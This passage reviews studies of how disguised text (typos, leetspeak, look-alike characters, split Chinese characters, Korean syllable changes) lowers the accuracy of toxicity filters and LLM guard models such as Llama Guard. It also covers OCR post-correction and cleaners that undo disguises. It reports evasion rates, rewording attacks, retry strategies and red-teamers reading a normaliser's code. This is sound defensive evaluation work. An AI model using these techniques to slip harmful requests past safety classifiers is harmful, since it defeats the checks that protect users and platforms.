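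In February 2017, soon after the launch of Perspective API, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) altered the insults in nine sample phrases from the API's website. Typos, dots and spaces lowered the toxicity scores from 0.79–0.91 to 0.02–0.20. An alteration that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an obfuscator could build a reusable list. A year later, *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) tried the same nine altered phrases and got scores of 0.38–0.94. However, a new attack that changed word boundaries and added an unrelated word brought all nine below 0.40, the limit for Perspective's label "unlikely to be considered toxic". In 2022, *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) re-scored four altered phrases from earlier studies and found that their scores had risen from 0.07–0.27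 to 0.55–0.88. Published disguises evidently stop working after a while, but that is weak evidence about unpublished ones.

Classifiers have also become less vulnerable to unknown words. Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven research classifiers on hateful posts without spaces. The F1 scores of the five that read whole words fell to 0.01 or less, because each post had become a single unknown word. The scores of the two that read short character sequences fell only from 0.75 to about 0.55. Today's subword models can at least split an unknown word into fragments. Even so, *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier, found that the classifier's remaining failures on a hate speech test involved inserted spaces, look-alike characters and digits in place of letters. Its developers added a normaliser to undo such changes.

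### Fifteen systems on disguised requests

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models, plus the general-purpose model Mistral 7B with two sets of instructions. They used 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones.

A program picked out the keywords in each prompt, and the researchers altered every keyword in the same way. In one set of tests, they put a single typo in each keyword, using five kinds of typo, including swapped letters and slips to a neighbouring key. In another set, they used six kinds of camouflage, such as missing vowels, inserted spaces and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits or symbols, as in "g4rden". They also calculated a worst case for each set, in which a prompt counted as missed if at least one of its altered versions got through.

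The table shows seven of the systems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Unsafe missed, clean | Unsafe missed, worst typo | Unsafe missed, worst camouflage | Safe flagged, clean | Safe flagged, mixed typos | Safe flagged, leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 20 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3 | 44 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 43 |
| MD-Judge | 3 | 47 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
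| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 | 48 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50 | 99 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 92 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 92 |

Llama Guard 3 8B made up more than half of guard model downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in February 2025, so its weaknesses probably affected many products. It was still among the better systems. Every system except IBM's four Granite Guardian models missed at least 20% of unsafe prompts with the worst typos and at least 30% with the worst camouflage.

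These rates are rough, because with 100 prompts a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The unsafe prompts were also unusually blatant, and the same models would probably miss subtler requests more often. All the prompts were in English, and newer guard models may do better. A missed prompt doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, since the assistant itself may refuse.

Rewording a prompt can also get it past a guard model. Bassani and Sanchez reworded the unsafe prompts by hand, using euphemisms and hints in normal spelling, and Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32% of them, as many as with the most effective character alteration. Making a filter robust to altered characters would not fix this weakness.

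### When odd spelling counts as harm

The Granite Guardian models seem to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of harm. The four models flagged 1–3% of safe prompts in normal spelling and 92–99% of the same prompts in leetspeak. Their near-perfect detection of unsafe leetspeak is therefore very little evidence that they can recognize harmful content in it. If 10% of the leetspeak prompts a filter receives are harmful, and it flags all of those and 92% of the harmless ones, only about 11% of the prompts it flags are harmful. Flagging prompts at random would give 10%.

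The results for ciphers, which replace every letter according to a fixed code, support the same conclusion. With one cipher, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every prompt, safe or unsafe, and the other three Granite models flagged none. Apparently, none of the four could read the text, so each gave a default verdict.

But the Granite models could still process some disguised text. When the keywords had spaces between their letters, three of the four models missed at most 2% of unsafe prompts and flagged at most 4% of safe ones. A model can separate unsafe prompts from safe ones this well only if it can still detect what the text is about.

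Other developers' models also had this problem to a lesser degree. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 21% of safe prompts in leetspeak and none in normal spelling. A developer might accept that, since few people write harmless requests in leetspeak. False flags caused by typos are harder to accept because everyone makes typos. With one typo in each keyword, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged 40–62% of safe prompts, depending on the kind of typo, and the other Granite models flagged 7–27%. None of the remaining systems flagged more than 3%.

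Disguising a text is some evidence of bad intent, but a model can easily learn to give it too much weight if most disguised texts in its training data are harmful. Bassani and Sanchez note that the Granite models were among the few they tested whose developers reported training on adversarial attacks.

A more recent report, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), describes the same trade-off in a small guard model trained to withstand obfuscation. Over several rounds of training, its developers found that reducing one kind of error on obfuscated text repeatedly increased the other. On a Russian test set, the guard flagged 1.6% of harmless requests in their original form (69 of 4,234) and 13.9% of altered ones (500 of 3,599).

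### Disguising the words that decide the verdict

A disguise could mislead a filter by hiding the harmful words or just by making the text look strange. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in Chinese, where most characters consist of smaller parts. They either split a character into its parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口, or used similar shapes from other scripts, so that 加 becomes カロ, two letters of Japanese katakana. Two annotators who saw the altered forms without any context still identified the original character 99% of the time.

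In each of 980 texts, the team marked the words that decide the label, such as an insult, a threat or the name of the targeted group. They then altered only these words, only the rest of the text, or both. Twelve general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the original and altered versions, which gave 176,916 comparisons.

| Altered part of the text | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Correct verdicts that stayed correct |
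|---|---|---|
| Deciding words only | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Background only | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |
| All comparisons | 5.0 | 75.7% |

Overall, the false negative rate rose by 6.1 percentage points and the false positive rate (FPR) by 4.7. Hiding the deciding words did more damage than altering the background, but the FPR rose almost as much when only the background changed (4.8 points) as when only the deciding words did (5.1). Strange-looking text may therefore cause false alarms regardless of which words are altered. Wang and colleagues warn moderators against treating unusual writing as harmful, since dialect, mixed scripts and playful typography are innocent reasons for it.

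The models lost almost a quarter of their correct verdicts, but accuracy fell by only 5 points because many wrong verdicts became right. Some of this is probably instability on borderline texts, where almost any change might flip the verdict. In a balanced subset of 157 texts, the models matched the reference label on only about 65% of the originals. Human annotators also disagreed often before they settled on the labels, with a kappa of 0.33 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

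Ten of the models can also read images, so the team showed them pictures of the same texts. For the balanced subset, the table gives the share of correct verdicts that stayed correct.

| Input | Characters split into parts | Look-alikes from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text (12 models) | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Image (10 models) | 78.1% | 80.7% |

Katakana letters have different character codes from the Chinese parts they imitate, but they look similar in an image. The models handled split characters better as text, perhaps because the parts are ordinary Chinese characters that the models know. A platform that turned every post into an image would therefore trade one weakness for another. Warning the models about disguised characters helped in all four cases, but only by 1.0–1.5 percentage points.

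The models also wrote out the message they had recovered from the obfuscated text. In over a quarter of their answers, they recovered it well enough but still chose the wrong label. The obfuscation may not have caused most of these errors, because the models also often disagreed with the reference labels on the original texts.

### Small classifiers on disguised Korean

Korean offers even more ways to disguise a word. Its letters combine into syllable blocks, so writers can change one letter of a block, swap whole blocks or use a similar-looking block, and native speakers will usually still understand. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, 2025) collected such changes from review sites such as Agoda and Google Maps and sorted them into five classes: sound, shape, transliteration, changes to spacing or syllable order, and added symbols.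 They then applied two, three or four classes at once to 2,294 matched pairs of toxic and neutral sentences to create the KOTOX dataset.

The team trained three small classifiers on the undisguised sentences and tested them on both forms. The table shows F1 scores.

| Classifier | Original sentences | Disguised sentences |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 76.7 | 65.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.9 | 70.0 |
| XLM-R | 95.1 | 53.7 |

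Half of the sentences are toxic, so random guessing would score about 50. XLM-R, the best classifier on ordinary Korean, scored close to that on disguised Korean. A developer who chose a model by its score on ordinary text would therefore have picked the worst one for disguised text. After training on disguised examples, XLM-R scored 89.6, so the disguised sentences still contained enough information to classify most of them correctly.

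People were far better than the models at restoring disguised text. Three native speakers restored 500 disguised sentences with an average score of 82 out of 100 on chrF, which measures how many short character sequences match the original. The language model Qwen2.5 scored 36 on the same task, even after training on KOTOX.

A version of HateBERT trained on KOTOX had its lowest error rate, 27%, on sentences with disguises based on sound. The rate was 35% for changes to spacing or syllable order and 36% for added symbols. But every sentence combined at least two types of disguise, and an error counted against each of them, whichever one caused it. Tests with one type per sentence would rank them more clearly.

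### How realistic are these tests?

People who want their readers to understand them rarely disguise every word. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) asked three people which words they would alter in 100 real posts if they wanted to get hateful posts past a filter. They ranked the words from these answers, disguised one listed word in each test post, and compared the damage with that from other ways of choosing words. The figures are averages over 12 kinds of disguise and a range of classifiers.

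| Disguised words | Relative loss in F1 |
|---|---|
| Every word of more than three letters | 16% |
| One word from the list that people chose | 13% |
| One word that matters most to a trained classifier | 13% |
| One word from general lists of hateful words | 11% |
| One random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% |
| One random word | 3% |

Disguising a single word chosen by intuition did about four-fifths as much damage as disguising nearly the whole post, and as much as disguising a word chosen with inside knowledge of a classifier. People evidently have a good sense of which words a filter relies on. Random changes did little damage, as Hosseini and colleagues had also noticed with Perspective API. Testing with random typos therefore shows how a filter handles ordinary slips, but underestimates the damage deliberate obfuscation can do.

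Tests that alter everything can instead overstate the effect of obfuscation. On a second dataset, disguising every longer word reduced F1 by 35%, compared with 13% for disguising only the word that mattered most to a classifier. Aggarwal and Zesch used the human list on only one dataset, and their classifiers are older and simpler than current guard models, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of the losses. Their results suggest that altering every keyword, as in the test of 15 systems, is harsher than what many people would do. Combining up to four classes of disguise in one Korean sentence may be harsher still.

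Spellings invented by a program can also be unrealistic. For *NoisyHate*, Ye and colleagues used a BERT classifier to find the most important word in each toxic comment, then replaced it with an altered spelling that people had used on social media. Crowd workers checked whether each replacement was believable, which left 1,339 of 2,120 comments. They rejected more than 30% of the spellings with missing letters or special characters, which suggests that many disguises in automated tests would not convince a human reader.

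With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective API caught 81.4% of the comments in their original form and 67.2% with one word changed to a spelling that somebody had really used. BERT caught only 55.7% of the altered comments, but the comparison is unfair to it because another BERT model had chosen which words to alter. In the 2025 version of the study, Ye and colleagues report that the spellings people use have different characteristics from those that algorithms generate.

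The comments are still partly artificial, since the person who invented a spelling did not write the comment it appears in. They are also all toxic, so the dataset cannot show whether a filter simply flags any unusual spelling. The Korean study came closer to real use by testing 144 disguised reviews from travel and map sites. Three models trained on KOTOX restored these reviews less accurately (chrF 22–31) than the artificial sentences (chrF 34–40), even though the rules used to make the artificial sentences combined several disguises.

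None of these tests includes people who try again after a filter blocks them, but the results for Llama Guard 3 8B give some idea of how much persistence helps. Each kind of typo got 6–13% of unsafe prompts through, about 9% on average, while 20% got through with at least one of the five. If the five kinds had succeeded independently, the figure would have been about 39%, so many of the same prompts must have got through with more than one kind. Someone whose request can get through with typos would soon succeed, while others might need a different kind of disguise. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users whose messages fail several times in a row, which would limit the number of attempts without changing the classifier.

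## How well can scanning errors be corrected after the fact?

The strongest language models can now remove most scanning errors from English, French and German text without using an image of the page. In a 2026 competition, the winning system cut the average error rate from 2.3% to 0.5%. Weaker models often add more errors than they remove. Researchers have barely studied how any of these models change slurs, threats and accounts of violence.

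### Detecting, proposing and choosing

Post-correction repairs OCR output from the text alone. Libraries want it because they scanned millions of pages years ago with poorer software and cannot afford to process them all again. Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025), in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, give an example from an 18th-century book, in which "house, picture, book, or garden" became "house, pi&ure, book, or garden". A traditional corrector would repair it in three steps:

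1. Detect suspect words. "Pi&ure" is in no dictionary, so the program flags it.
2. Propose candidates. The program lists words that the scanner could have misread this way, such as "picture" and "pasture".
3. Choose by context. The sentence is about works of art, so "picture" fits better.

A corrector chooses among candidate words by how likely each word is and how likely the misreading is, as in the 1990 spelling program. Even a corrector that chooses well can still leave many errors, because it repairs only the ones that were detected. If the detector finds 80% of the errors and the later steps repair 90% of those, 28% of the errors remain. A detector that relies on a dictionary also misses "burn" misread as "bum", since "bum" is a word too, and it flags genuine old words that the dictionary doesn't contain.

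Two earlier competitions, in 2017 and 2019, scored detection and correction separately. The best systems in 2019 used a version of BERT for each task.

### One model for all three steps

A sequence-to-sequence model reads the damaged passage and writes a new version token by token, without first listing suspect words or candidate corrections. A large language model does the same when asked to correct a text. Both use the whole passage to decide whether to copy or change the original at each point, which helps with errors that form another real word and with words that the scanner has split in two. However, nothing forces either model to copy the correct parts, so it can modernise a spelling, drop a sentence or add a comment of its own.

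Training such a model requires many pairs of damaged and correct text. To create artificial pairs for *Scrambled text*, Bourne (2024) generated clean texts with a language model, then damaged them character by character with a Markov process, a random procedure in which each step depends only on the current state. Models trained on these pairs became significantly better at correcting OCR errors. The winners of the 2026 competition also used artificial pairs, with error probabilities taken from real OCR output.

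### The HIPE-OCRepair competition

That competition is the best recent comparison of correctors. In *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) gave four teams OCR output from 17th- to 20th-century newspapers and books. The official ranking used eight test sets of 30 or 100 passages each. The teams could not see the page images, and the organisers left out passages with a character error rate (CER) above 15%.

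The main measure was the character match error rate (cMER):

cMER = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

H is the number of characters that match the correct text, and S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions. The ordinary CER leaves I out of the denominator, so it can exceed 100%. If a model copies a 100-character passage perfectly and then adds 300 characters of commentary, the CER is 300% and the cMER is 75%. The organisers mainly wanted to make archives searchable, so they ignored capital letters and punctuation.

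A system can score well on average by greatly improving a few passages while slightly damaging many others. The organisers therefore added a preference score, which is the average across passages of +1 if correction lowered the passage's cMER, −1 if it raised it and 0 if it left it unchanged. A score of 0.36 could mean that 36% of passages improved and none got worse, or that 68% improved and 32% got worse.

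The table gives each team's best complete run in each language, with the cMER first and the preference score in brackets.

| Team | German | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| BnF-Mistral | 0.61% (0.83) | 0.46% (0.94) | 0.42% (0.93) |
| BLOCR | 1.53% (0.52) | 0.70% (0.89) | 0.96% (0.70) |
| L3i | 2.02% (0.43) | 1.80% (0.32) | 1.45% (0.33) |
| Zakaria-ENSIAS | incomplete | 1.76% (0.63) | 1.85% (0.60) |
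| No correction | 2.86% (0) | 2.15% (0) | 1.76% (0) |

BnF-Mistral, a team from the National Library of France and Mistral AI, adapted its model the most. It trained a 24-billion-parameter model further on about 80 billion tokens of the library's pre-1900 documents and on other multilingual text, then on about 10,000 competition samples and artificial pairs. BLOCR, from the British Library, only wrote instructions for existing models, using DeepSeek for English and Gemma 3 for the other two languages. It still tied with BnF-Mistral on one of the two English test sets.

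The L3i team at the University of La Rochelle trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the competition's pairs. The team also tried a version that first marked likely errors, as a traditional corrector would. That version did worse, which the team attributed to a lack of training data.

Zakaria-ENSIAS used a model with 8 billion parameters and no extra training. In French, the model improved far more passages than it damaged, yet the average error rate rose from 1.76% to 1.85%, so a few bad failures must have outweighed many small repairs. Those failures could matter more than the average for a harm filter, because a badly rewritten passage may have lost its meaning altogether.

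### Overcorrection of nearly clean text

Correcting the text of a good scan can improve it only a little and can easily make it worse. For three of the German test sets, the organisers took pages from old books and deliberately degraded some of the images. The table shows the best result at each noise level.

| Noise added to the images | cMER before correction | Best cMER after correction | Reduction |
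|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 0.29% | 28% |
| Light | 2.40% | 0.54% | 78% |
| Moderate | 5.46% | 0.82% | 85% |

A corrector that repairs three-quarters of the wrong characters but spoils 0.5% of the right ones would leave about 35 errors on a page of 2,000 characters that started with 100. On a page of the same length with 8 errors, it would repair 6 but add about 10, leaving about 12. Ehrmann and colleagues describe this overcorrection as a recurring problem on low-noise text. The BnF-Mistral run that came top or joint top on seven test sets did not win on the remaining one, which had the cleanest pages.

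The winning team also had a model check each correction for invented, missing or needlessly changed text, with up to three retries. The check flagged 42% of the corrections at first and 6% after the retries.

### Why other studies disagree

Other studies report anything from large gains to serious damage. Kanerva and colleagues tested seven models on 18th-century English books and on Finnish newspapers from 1836–1918. They found clear gains in English but concluded that none of the open models was usable for Finnish. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of extracting text from Spanish publications about the Visigoths, with and without correction by Qwen3 8B. Correction lowered overall accuracy for all five. By contrast, *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based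 Systems* (Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues, 2026) reports reducing the character error rate on Swiss newspapers to 1.53%.

| Study | Text | Corrector | Change in character errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanerva and colleagues | English books | GPT-4o | 58% fewer |
| | English books | Llama 3.1 70B | 39% fewer |
| | Finnish newspapers | GPT-4o | 12% fewer |
| | Finnish newspapers | Gemma 2 27B | 19% more |
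| Gómez Rey and colleagues | Spanish, read by Tesseract | Qwen3 8B | CER from 10.9% to 21.2% |
| | Spanish, read by Marker | Qwen3 8B | CER from 1.3% to 17.2% |
| Konstantinidis and colleagues | Swiss newspapers, read by Google | Qwen3.7 Max | CER from 2.90% to 1.53% |
| | Swiss newspapers, read by Google | Qwen3 32B | CER from 2.90% to 3.42% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. On the Swiss newspapers, Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced character errors by an average of 44.5% across five OCR engines, while Qwen3 32B increased them by 2.4%. Qwen3 32B, the smaller model, tended to add text instead of just repairing it.

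Model size cannot explain all of these results, though. Zakaria-ENSIAS also used Qwen3 8B and reduced errors in English. That team removed the model's comments and went back to the original text if the answer was much too short or too long. In the Spanish study, the model sometimes returned explanations despite instructions not to. Such extra text can make a score much worse. On the English books, Llama 3.1 70B scored −54% (more errors than before) until Kanerva and colleagues removed everything that did not line up with the original, which changed the score to the 39% improvement in the table.

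The measured benefit of correction also depends on whether modernized spelling counts as an error. Older English books often print "s" as "ſ", and older Finnish texts often have "w" where modern ones have "v". Models tend to write the modern letter. If that counts as an error, GPT-4o's gain in English shrinks from 58% to 35%, and its 12% gain in Finnish becomes a 10% loss. None of the open models officially supported Finnish, which probably explains most of their failure in that language.

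The Spanish study also included pages with several columns, where the software sometimes read straight across from one column to the next. A model that corrects one paragraph at a time cannot put the text back in order. Even so, correction raised word accuracy on these pages for two of the five methods, in one case from 69.5% to 72.3%.

The 1.53% is the best result from 50 combinations of OCR engine and corrector, all tested on the same 94 short passages, so a fresh sample would probably give a slightly worse result. About one word in twenty was still wrong, which is a lot for a filter that looks for particular words.

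### Reading the page again

If the images still exist, a newer OCR model can reread them. On the Swiss newspapers, Google's OCR service had a CER of 2.90% without any correction. After the best correction, Tesseract's output still had a CER of 6.24%, and output from EasyOCR, another free engine, had 3.41%. Correcting poor OCR output was therefore less effective than starting with better output. In the Spanish study, Marker, a recent document reader, outperformed every other method without any correction.

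Large-scale rereading has already begun. Digital Commonwealth's *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released* announces a collection of 1.47 million newspaper scans from 1795–1930, with text produced by a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). Such material can contain much that a harm filter would flag. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026), a report on turning historical newspapers into usable text, warns of racism, sexism and colonial attitudes in the data.

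FineBooks, a project of the AI company Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, tests whether open models are good enough for this work. Majstorovic and van Strien report in *FineBooks* that the project compared 14 such models on 2,165 expert-transcribed pages. The project's *BHL OCR Leaderboard* scores ordinary and nearly empty pages separately, because a model that reads full pages well may invent long stretches of text when there is little to read. It also scores each model with and without the old "ſ".

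The test pages come from only six volumes, so the margins of error are wide and small differences in rank mean little. All six are works of natural history, which presumably contain few threats or insults. Accuracy can be much lower on more varied material. *Churro* (2025) describes a model trained specially for historical documents. It scored 82.3% on print and 70.1% on handwriting, higher than every other model in the test.

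Rereading also brings back some of the problems of post-correction, because a vision-language model may replace the text on the page with more likely text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) measured this by altering about 5% of the characters in ordinary web texts and turning the results into clear page images, so that the correct transcription was the altered text. When the alteration scrambled the letters inside a word, the OCR model olmOCR-2 restored the original word 59% of the time and Qwen3.5-4B did so 27% of the time. Traditional OCR software and Gemini 3 Flash never did, so strong vision-language models don't necessarily have this problem.

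Qwen3-VL-4B also made up to 7.3 times as many errors on the unaltered words as it did on a clean page. Lee and colleagues examined that model more closely and found that it rewrote up to 10% of altered words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. Many insults are short, so they may be more at risk than longer words.

Models behave similarly on real historical pages, so fluent output is poor evidence of an accurate reading. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of Uruguayan documents, found that vision-language models corrected some of the original spelling mistakes and left others. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on Ancient Greek and Arabic editions and found that they sometimes repeated themselves endlessly or switched to another script, which traditional OCR software did not do.

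### What happens to the words that decide a verdict?

A harm label can depend on a few words that hardly affect the average error rate. Suppose a page of 2,000 characters has 40 wrong ones, all in harmless words, and the only sign of harm is an old slur that the scanner read correctly. A corrector repairs 36 of the errors but treats the slur as a misreading and replaces it with a similar harmless word, which makes 4 more characters wrong. The character error rate (CER) falls from 2% to 0.4% and the page counts as improved under the preference score, but a filter would now probably pass the page.

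Archaic slurs seem especially vulnerable to miscorrection. Correctors learn mostly from modern text, in which these words are rare, and developers train many language models to avoid offensive language. Both could lead a corrector to substitute a milder word, but there seems to be no published test of whether correctors soften slurs or tone down violent passages.

There is better evidence that correctors modernise unusual words. In the Spanish study, Qwen3 8B changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". In *Historical Ink*, Manrique-Gómez, Montes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o mini to correct 19th-century Latin American newspapers and sorted its 830,951 changes using expert-checked rules. The rules classed only 12% of the changes as repairs of OCR errors and 78% as hallucinations, a category that included unwanted translation into modern Spanish. The team could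 discard the bad changes because it had automatically compared the original and corrected texts, which is impossible in a pipeline that keeps only the corrected text.

The same study has the most direct evidence on harmful passages. Microsoft's Azure service, which ran the correction model, rated 2,899 of the 64,077 passages (4.5%) as harmful, violent or sexual and blocked them from reaching the model. If these passages stay in the collection unchanged, they keep all their scanning errors, although they are probably the ones where accurate text matters most for a harm filter.

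An average would hide this too. If correction lowered the CER from 5% to 1% everywhere except in the blocked passages, which stayed at 5%, the overall figure would be about 1.2%. The HIPE-OCRepair scoring has the same weakness because it uses the original OCR text whenever a system returns nothing.

Blocking can affect a much larger share of a violent text. *LLMs for Translation* reports that Gemini's safety settings flagged 14–23% of the memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman prisoner of war, and left passages untranslated. A model correcting scanning errors under the same settings might well leave similar gaps. Because blocks are recorded, a developer can send those passages to a person, whereas a softened slur goes unnoticed unless someone compares the corrected text with the original.

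A corrector can also add harmful text that was never on the page, as OCRonos may have done in some of Celadon's training samples. The filter would then remove a harmless document.

Good benchmark results may not carry over to the texts where scanning errors matter most. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (Beyene and Dancy, 2026) found that Black historical newspapers rarely appear in OCR training data or benchmarks. A model could score well on those benchmarks and still misread reports of racist violence or the slurs they quote.

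Researchers could test this directly with BLN600 (Thomas, 2024), a set of 600 images from 19th-century British newspapers, chosen partly because they mention crime, with both OCR output and hand-typed transcriptions. They could mark every slur, threat and violent act in the transcriptions, run several correctors on the OCR output, and count how many of the marked words survive, change or disappear, and how many harmful words appear only after correction. The images were also chosen for readability, so the losses on badly damaged newspapers would probably be greater.

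## Does cleaning user text first restore the filter's verdict?

Cleaning a message before classifying it usually restores the filter's verdict when the changes to the text can be reversed, as with invisible characters or decorative fonts. It helps much less with typos and inserted spaces, which leave the original word uncertain. People who know how a cleaner works can also often get around it. Cleaners range from fixed character-replacement tables to language models that rewrite the whole message.

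### Normal forms and look-alike tables

The simplest cleaner is Unicode normalisation. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, sometimes allows the same text to be stored in more than one way. The letter "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. One normal form, NFC, stores both the same way. Another, NFKC, also replaces stylistic variants with plain characters, so a decorative "g" becomes an ordinary one, but "x²" becomes "x2". The Unicode Consortium warns that such forms lose information and are best kept for restricted uses such as identifiers.

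Neither NFC nor NFKC changes the Cyrillic "а" in "gаrden", because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin "a". Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, put look-alike spellings from real posts into 28,746 tweets and measured how closely the output of each cleaning method matched the originals. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.64 without cleaning, 0.64 after NFC and 0.62 after NFKD, a close relative of NFKC.

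Software that transliterates Cyrillic reached 0.77–0.78, but it converts letters by sound. The Cyrillic "р" looks like a "p" but sounds like an "r", so "apple" with a Cyrillic second "p" comes out as "aprle".

A look-alike table converts letters by shape instead. Unicode publishes one with about 6,565 entries, intended for spotting suspicious names. The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, points out that the accompanying standard rules out using the table to rewrite identifiers. NFKC turns the old letter "ſ" into "s", but the table turns it into "f", so a filter that applied the table to an old book would change "houſe" into "houfe". Tables also go out of date. In a collection of offensive tweets, Cooper and colleagues found new look-alikes in every year from 2009 to 2022.

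### Undoing spaces, repeats and symbols

*Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer, which uses rules for inserted characters as well as look-alike tables. The program splits a message at the spaces and counts the punctuation marks inside each word. If a word has too many, the program removes them and joins the single letters that remain, unless the word looks like a web address. It also has a list of toxic words that people often censor, and fills in the missing letters when a censored word has the same first letter, last letter and length as a word on the list.

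The team tested it on 4,120 posts with five hate speech classifiers, all already trained on posts that people wrote to fool earlier versions. The table shows the average of the five published scores, out of 100.

| Alteration | Score without cleaning | Score after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Look-alikes from other scripts | 55.5 | 73.5 |
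| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Keyboard symbols, such as "@" for "a" | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The first three alterations are close to what Shannon called distortion, which a receiver can undo exactly. Deleting an invisible character from inside an English word loses nothing, because one almost never belongs there, but a space might belong where it appears, so the program has to guess whether to remove it. The program has no rules for typos and did almost nothing about keyboard symbols.

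People who knew the normaliser's rules avoided the alterations it handles well. Members of a red team, whose job is to attack their own company's systems, wrote 98 disguised hateful texts. In the first half of the session they used tricks they had seen online, and in the second half they could read the normaliser's code. Cleaning raised the classifiers' average score on these texts only from 39.5 to 41.3, mainly because many of the texts used typos and keyboard symbols. The team does not report scores for undisguised versions of the texts, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with spelling.

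*Baszta* describes a similar cleaner for Polish that replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, closes up spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns leetspeak back into letters. Its developers altered 520 prompts in six ways and gave each version to their classifier, which decides separately on five kinds of harm. The classifier's macro-F1 score was 0.496 on the unaltered prompts. A decision counts as changed if it differs from the one on the unaltered prompt.

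| Alteration | Score, uncleaned | Score, cleaned | Decisions changed, uncleaned | Decisions changed, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
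| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Cleaning recovered 6.9 of the 9 points lost to the alterations. The developers chose not to restore missing accents because the result would be ambiguous. For example, the Polish "sąd" (court) without its accent becomes "sad" (orchard), and a cleaner can't determine which word the writer meant.

The developers call the test "a partly closed loop". They wrote both the program that altered the text and the one that undid the changes, and the classifier had seen three of the six kinds of alteration in training. The results therefore apply to disguises that the developers could generate, and someone who adapts to the cleaner would probably get past the filter more often. Almost all the prompts were harmful, so the test could not show whether cleaning causes false alarms.

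How much cleaning helps also depends on the classifier. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues tested cleaning rules for look-alike characters and spaced-out letters on Facebook posts that beg for likes or comments. They altered almost every word, using ten kinds of disguise, and the rules covered only five of them. The AUC of a classifier based on short character sequences fell from 0.790 to 0.635, and cleaning brought it back to 0.751, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. BERT fell from 0.713 to 0.612 and recovered only to 0.649. The character-based classifier probably coped better with the misspellings that the rules didn't fix.

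### Correcting the spelling from context

A spelling corrector can repair typos that no table lists. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, built one for deliberate misspellings. When a word is not in its vocabulary, the program lists the real words that are the fewest edits away. It then chooses the one whose word embedding fits the surrounding words best. For each candidate c, it tries to build the candidate's embedding v_c out of the neighbours' embeddings v_i and measures what is left over:

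misfit(c) = min ‖Σ a_i v_i − v_c‖² / ‖v_c‖

The program picks the weights a_i that minimise the misfit. It repeats this with one, two, three and four neighbours on each side, gives the narrower windows more weight, and chooses the candidate with the lowest total.

Gong and colleagues misspelt the most toxic word in each of 2,380 comments that Perspective API had scored above 0.5. In the lowest of five toxicity bands, this cut the average score from 0.55 to 0.33. Their spelling corrector restored 84% of the misspelt words, compared with 32–71% for three standard tools, and brought the toxicity scores closer to the originals than those tools did. The team shows the corrected scores only in a chart, without figures for the recovery. Some comments scored higher after correction than they had originally, because the corrector also repaired insults that the commenter had misspelt.

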